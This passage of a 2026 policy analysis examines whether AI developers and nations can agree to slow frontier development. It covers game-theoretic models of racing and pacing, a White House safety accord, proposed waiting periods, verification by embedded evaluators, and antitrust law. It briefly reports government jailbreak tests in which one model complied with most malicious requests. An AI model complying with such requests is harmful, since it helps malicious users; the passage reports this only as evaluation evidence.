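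The commitment to match competitors' safety applies to both leaders and followers, but one careless rival is enough to cancel it. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time. When Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one close competitor is careless, which is roughly the situation now, its policy doesn't require it to delay. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

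OpenAI's condition instead allows the company to reduce its protections if another developer releases a model with a dangerous capability without safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep stronger protections than the other developer. A leader can't use the exception while it is the only company with a dangerous capability. If rivals catch up within four months and release their models without safeguards, the leader's stricter standard may last only four months. Google DeepMind's framework says more broadly that adopting the protections may depend on whether other organisations do the same, and it doesn't distinguish between leaders and followers.

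### Whether a national lead buys time for safety

Countries face a similar choice. In *2028*, Anthropic estimates that the US currently leads China by several months or more, and argues for extending that lead to 12 to 24 months, partly because a close race would make safety harder. Companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also thinks a large American lead would make productive safety talks with China more likely.

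The evidence that Chinese developers are less careful is fairly strong. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests using a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are reasons to prefer an American lead, but they don't show that a longer lead would make American companies more careful. That would require the companies to slow down when their lead allowed it.

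Abiri argues that countries should not give up safety rules to get ahead. That strategy makes sense only if a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, safety rules slow innovation significantly, and winning the race makes a country more secure. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, arguing that AI capabilities spread within months, that well-designed rules can help companies innovate and attract investment, and that deregulation leaves every country more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that people can't control.

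The claim about lasting leads can be checked with the same calculation as a pause, except that the country gains time instead of losing it. Suppose a country gains three months by dropping its safety rules. If λ is −0.5, only about a week of that lead remains after five years, so the country has weakened its safety for very little. If λ is +0.5, the three months become three years, and a government that cared only about winning might accept the risk. Abiri's argument about lasting leads is therefore strong for leads like those seen so far, but much weaker if automated research makes them compound. The arguments about innovation and security don't depend on λ.

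Anthropic and Abiri disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic wants to lengthen the US lead with export controls and measures against distillation, not by removing safety rules, and Amodei supports new safety rules. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic and Abiri disagree mainly about whether policy can make the lead last. The Chinese lag on Epoch AI's index was 133 days in July, well short of the 12 months at the bottom of Anthropic's range, so the evidence so far favours Abiri.

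A chip advantage would help the United States recover from a pause by pushing its lead back towards its usual size. At the diffusion rate in Gan's model of rival countries, the United States would regain about three quarters of the lost ground within a year of resuming at its old speed. But the chip advantage would not help if, during the pause, China passed the threshold at which its own lead began to compound.

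One company's pause may not shorten the national lead, because the lead depends on the best American developer. If Anthropic pauses while OpenAI is level with it, the United States stays just as far ahead of China. So fear of China is a weak argument against a six-week delay by one of several closely matched American companies. It is a stronger argument against a delay by all of them, or by one that is well ahead of the others.

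Lifland thinks that even successfully lengthening the American lead would not be enough. Reducing the risk to a very low level would probably take many years of slower development, and the lead is much shorter than that. If this view is right, a lead of 12 to 24 months could allow time for better security and more testing, but the United States would still need China to slow down too.

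## Agreements among rivals to slow down

A developer that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals. If they all slow down together, nobody has to lose ground, but each has to believe that the others are keeping to the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking companies would agree to slow down without a government to enforce the agreement. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

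### When two rivals would slow down together

In the model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the highest capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. A pause does not remove this danger immediately, because the existing AI stays above the threshold until safety work catches up.

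A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances. Suppose α is 30% and β is 25% for each year of progress at full speed, and safety work advances half as fast as capability could (g = 0.5). If both companies race, their profits grow by 5% a year. If both advance only as fast as the threshold rises, their profits grow by 2.5% a year. Let h be the yearly rate of disasters above the threshold, and assume for simplicity that it is the same however far above the threshold the companies are.

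| Danger, h | In the example | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2.5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 2.5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% a year | Only pacing |

Racing means going at full speed whatever the other company does. Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then slows down or pauses until the follower catches up. Once they are level and safety work has caught up, both advance at the threshold speed.

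In the lowest range, the extra growth from racing is worth more than the safety, so either company would break an agreement. In the middle range, both would be better off if both slowed down, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too, because slowing down would gain it only a short period of safety in exchange for its lead. In the highest range, a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. Its profits would grow 15 points a year more slowly, but that loss would be smaller than the danger it avoided for as long as it stayed ahead.

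The next table applies the model's formulas to the same example, discounting future profits at 10% a year. If the companies start level at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 13.3 times a company's current yearly profit.

| Danger a year | Value of racing | Longest lead a leader would give up | Longest pause for safety work to catch up | Longest time progress can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
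| 3% | 12.5 | 3 months | 1.2 years | 6 months |
| 5% | 10.0 | 15 months | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 6.7 | 4.0 years | 8.0 years | 8.9 years |

A leader with a longer lead than the maximum in the table would rather keep racing than wait for its rival. Evenly matched companies would also keep racing if safety work were too far behind, because a long pause would expose them to the danger for years while their profits did not grow. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before capability rises far above the threshold.

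Faster safety research also helps. If safety work advanced 80% as fast as capability could, pacing would become possible at a danger of 1% a year instead of 2.5%, because the companies would give up less growth by keeping to the threshold.

Gan is more pessimistic, and argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold at all. The models differ because Gan's developers each fix their research share for the whole race, so none can respond when a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, the threat of a renewed race can keep both companies to the agreement. Real companies can respond to each other, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they can respond only after they notice what a rival has done.

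### Why a hidden lead makes cheating attractive

Fudenberg and Koh model this problem by letting each company see its rival's progress only after a delay, L. A company that secretly races during that delay builds a lead of L(1 − g). In the example, six months of secret racing produces a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. The rival then starts racing too, but the cheater stays ahead and earns more until a disaster.

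The last column of the table shows how long the delay can be before a company gains by cheating. At a danger of 3% a year, a delay of just over six months is enough to break the agreement. At higher levels of danger, a renewed race would hurt the cheater more, so the agreement can survive a longer delay. However, with any delay, both companies could still race from the start, however great the danger, so they could see the benefit of an agreement and still fail to start one.

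The model has no flywheel. A company's top speed is the same whether it is ahead or behind, so a lead stays constant when both companies race. To see what a flywheel would change, suppose the danger is 5% a year and one company races secretly for a year, which gives it a six-month lead.

| What happens to the lead after discovery | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks (λ = −0.5 a year) | 10.3 | 13.3 |
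| Stays constant | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Grows for five years (λ = +0.5 a year), then stays constant | About 41 | 13.3 |

Adding a flywheel doesn't change the value of pacing, because companies that are level have no lead for it to increase. But it makes cheating worth about three times as much as pacing, and the rival's threat to start racing no longer deters cheating because the rival can't catch up. The calculation keeps the danger at 5% even though the leader would be moving further above the threshold. If the danger rose with capability, the gain from cheating would be smaller.

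A self-reinforcing lead also makes a leader less willing to wait for its rival, since it would give up the lead's future growth as well as the lead itself. If leads erode instead, a party that cheats on the agreement gains little that lasts, and a leader that honors it gives up an advantage it would soon have lost anyway.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The leading American developers' first agreement since the debate on pacing began covers safety checks, not speed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the representatives as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for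 xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into other systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

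The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The text does not limit how fast a company develops AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work, but they would offset part of the gain by racing faster. As safety improves, each month of delay prevents less harm, while the reward for arriving first stays the same.

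Gan's results for three developers show the size of this effect. In the first three rows, every developer must spend a given share of its compute on safety. In the last two, safety research becomes more productive.

| Change in safety work | Share of compute spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of compute (starting point) | 50% | 75% |
| 10% of compute | 59% | 68% |
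| 25% of compute | 75% | 54% |
| 5% of compute, 1.25 times as productive | 61% | 66% |
| 5% of compute, 1.5 times as productive | 78% | 59% |

If developers had kept their research at 50% in the fourth row, the risk would have fallen to 63%, so racing cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. In the fifth row, it cancels a third. Safety work therefore still helps, but much less than it would with a limit on speed. If developers used 25% of their compute for safety and also followed Gan's common rule, the risk would be only 4%.

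These results do not measure how well the audits would work. Outside auditors could also help with a later agreement on speed, because they would see internal models. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals might still learn about each other's progress only on release day.

### Proposals that would limit speed

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. In his November essay, Amodei moved from cooperation between companies to legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and audits, and give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The other two principles are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pacing frontier development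 more generally.

The speed limit is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation of frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Under Amodei's proposals, the government could also block the release, internal training, or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

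Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide ranges, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

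The waiting period could do more to stop leads from compounding than those delays suggest. If a leader normally used each model privately for three months before selling it, a 90-day wait would remove its head start in using the model for research, because rivals could buy access by the time the leader could begin. The leader would still have its private methods and any advantage in compute, and it could restore its head start by postponing the sale.

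For the broader aim of pacing, Amodei favours stopping models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. Capability thresholds are better matched to the danger, but someone has to decide whether a company's safety measures are good enough, and Lifland expects disputes over these decisions because risk assessment is still immature. A compute cap is simpler to apply, but it would also stop some harmless research, and researchers could still find better methods with the compute they have left.

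The largest disagreement is over how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland and the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. They think the pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China insisted on racing, they would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing, and to try to slow China down in other ways.

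Their argument assumes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. In Gan's scenario, the best common rule adds 51 months of development time, more than ten times China's lag as of July 2026. This is not independent evidence, because Gan takes the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project. If one or two extra years were enough, a domestic slowdown combined with measures to extend the American lead might work.

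### What the United States and China have done

When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation, as Amodei notes with approval. A hotline could prevent one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit development or let either side check the other's work. No Chinese company signed the Accord. China also threatened countermeasures that September over American accusations of distillation.

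Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips. These aims may conflict. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, an American leader facing a danger of 5% a year would give up a four-month lead for a lasting agreement, but not a 24-month lead, the top of the range Anthropic hopes for. With the longer lead, it would want an agreement that kept it ahead, which China would have less reason to accept.

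The United States could also offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, for example. This would be safer if the agreement limited how both countries used the extra chips, since China could otherwise take the chips and resume racing.

### Checking what companies have not released

An agreement on speed has to cover unreleased models. Gan notes that a developer can improve its odds of winning by secretly moving faster while the others keep to a common rule. With three evenly matched developers and Gan's main numbers, arriving six months early would raise the cheater's chance of winning from 33% to 44%.

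Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, such as METR staff, as a remedy. Evaluators who track internal research shorten the delay before rivals learn of a breach, and they could confirm that a company is within the limit without revealing how its methods work. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it kept much of the evidence behind METR's October assessment from the public. Rivals will trust an evaluator's conclusion only if they believe the evaluator saw everything important and was free to report a breach.

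Knowing rivals' capabilities does not always make a race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but they make only one choice and cannot agree to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep adjusting their speed, so seeing each other's progress helps them enforce an agreement. Companies might therefore do better to agree on limits first and reveal their internal capabilities as part of the agreement.

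Inspectors have to check different things for different limits. They can count chips and measure a data centre's power use, so a cap on total research compute is probably the easiest to verify. A limit on the size of single training runs would miss a lot, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Verifying a waiting period requires access to internal records showing which model the researchers used and when. Secret data centres are a greater problem in agreements between countries, and each government would worry that foreign inspectors might steal model weights or methods.

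Some of the necessary tools do not exist yet. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

### Competition law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to slow down would mean offering customers less than they could have had. In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the companies' leaders colluded through their public replies to Amodei's essay, and that the slowdown shortchanged paying subscribers.

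The companies might argue that publicly supporting a policy is not a binding agreement. But a binding agreement would need commitments and monitoring that could make it look like a cartel. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

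Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption. Many thought courts could apply the rule of reason, under which they weigh an agreement's benefits and harms to competition. Several wanted guidance from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, which can tell companies in advance how they view a particular plan. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

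Another expert thought the rule of reason might not help, because it may not let a court excuse harm to competition on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. A pact to delay better models could face the same problem, since its main benefit is safety.

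Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety. Gan points to one, a federal law that gives qualifying research ventures and standards work a rule-of-reason review. These routes seem well suited to shared tests, incident reports and the Accord's meetings on standards, but they are less certain to protect a limit on research speed.

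Legislation would largely avoid the problem, because companies don't need an agreement with one another if a law limits every developer's speed. One of the Chamber's experts also favours regulation, but on the grounds that the major developers have already shown that their own incentives do not lead them to make AI safe.

### Whether pacing protects incumbents

The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" expresses a wider suspicion that leading companies want to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they propose their own way to structure safety talks.

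Economic theory gives some support to the suspicion that rivals would profit from agreeing to slow down. Gan's common rule is the research speed that maximises the developers' joint expected value, which is also what a cartel would choose. The calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI and what everyone outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe. An agreement can therefore make the developers richer and the public safer at the same time, so the companies' financial interest in it doesn't settle whether it is a good idea.

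Whether an agreement to slow down protects incumbents depends on its terms. A rule that makes every company wait the same number of months keeps them in the same order. A ceiling on capability lets smaller companies catch up while the leaders wait, and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy also ends with the two companies level. Under either of these last two arrangements, the leading companies give up the lead that critics accuse them of protecting.

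Compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If audits and security cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. A law could exempt developers well below the frontier and pay for testing from public funds. It could also let an agency, instead of the companies, decide when to raise a limit on AI development, which would make it harder for companies to delay a competitor under the pretext of safety.

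### Developers outside the deal

An agreement among American companies does not bind anyone else. Suppose the best Chinese model is 4.4 months behind, as in July 2026, and its developer makes progress independently. If American companies halved their speed, the Chinese developer would catch up in about nine months.

A follower would take much longer to overtake the leader if it relied on copying. In the earlier example of Gan's diffusion model, the gap settles at about 38 points when the leader gains 5 points a month. If the leader slowed to 2.5 points a month, the gap would shrink to about 14 points and stop there, because the follower would have less to copy. The argument that China would overtake a slower America is therefore strongest if Chinese developers can advance quickly without American models and methods. The evidence on Kimi K3 suggests that they can, at least in part.

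The same reasoning applies to a smaller American company or an open-weight developer that refuses to join. The United States could bind its own companies by law and make access to advanced chips depend on following the rules. Chip restrictions work less well against a country that can make its own chips, so a slowdown of several years would eventually need China's participation. A shorter slowdown might not, as long as American companies stopped before their lead ran out.

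### Terms for different kinds of leads

When leads erode, fairly simple terms could work, because a cheater's advantage fades and the leader gives up little by waiting. Evaluators might need to report only every few months, and rivals could credibly threaten to resume racing if someone cheated. A ceiling on capability that rises as safety improves would suit this case, since rivals would probably have caught up soon anyway. Keeping the agreement going for years while developers outside it catch up would be harder.

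Rivals need much stricter terms when they are approaching a threshold beyond which a lead compounds. They have to agree before anyone reaches it, because a follower may be unable to punish a cheater afterwards. If safety work advances half as fast as capability could, a company that hides full-speed research for six months gains a three-month lead, which would grow to eight months within two years at λ = +0.5. Monthly checks would limit the initial lead to two weeks and the lead two years later to about six weeks. The terms should directly limit the use of AI for research, through waiting periods and compute caps, and should cover every country with a developer close to the threshold.

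Rivals in this position could also agree to share the prize. Suppose the winner in Gan's main example had to put half its prize into a fund that all three developers divided equally. Going by Gan's results for a smaller prize, research would fall from 50% of compute to about 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%, without any limit on speed. Companies could hardly agree to share profits this way under existing antitrust law, but governments might negotiate something similar by guaranteeing each other access to the benefits of advanced AI.

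A leader that is far ahead has little reason to accept terms that make it wait for everyone else. But it has room to slow down, and an agreement could let it stay ahead as long as it uses the time for safety and lets outsiders verify this. The followers would slow down too, and would receive access to the leader's AI and guarantees that the leader will not use it against them. Those guarantees matter most to a hostile government, which might otherwise risk using an unsafe system because it sees no other way to avoid defeat.
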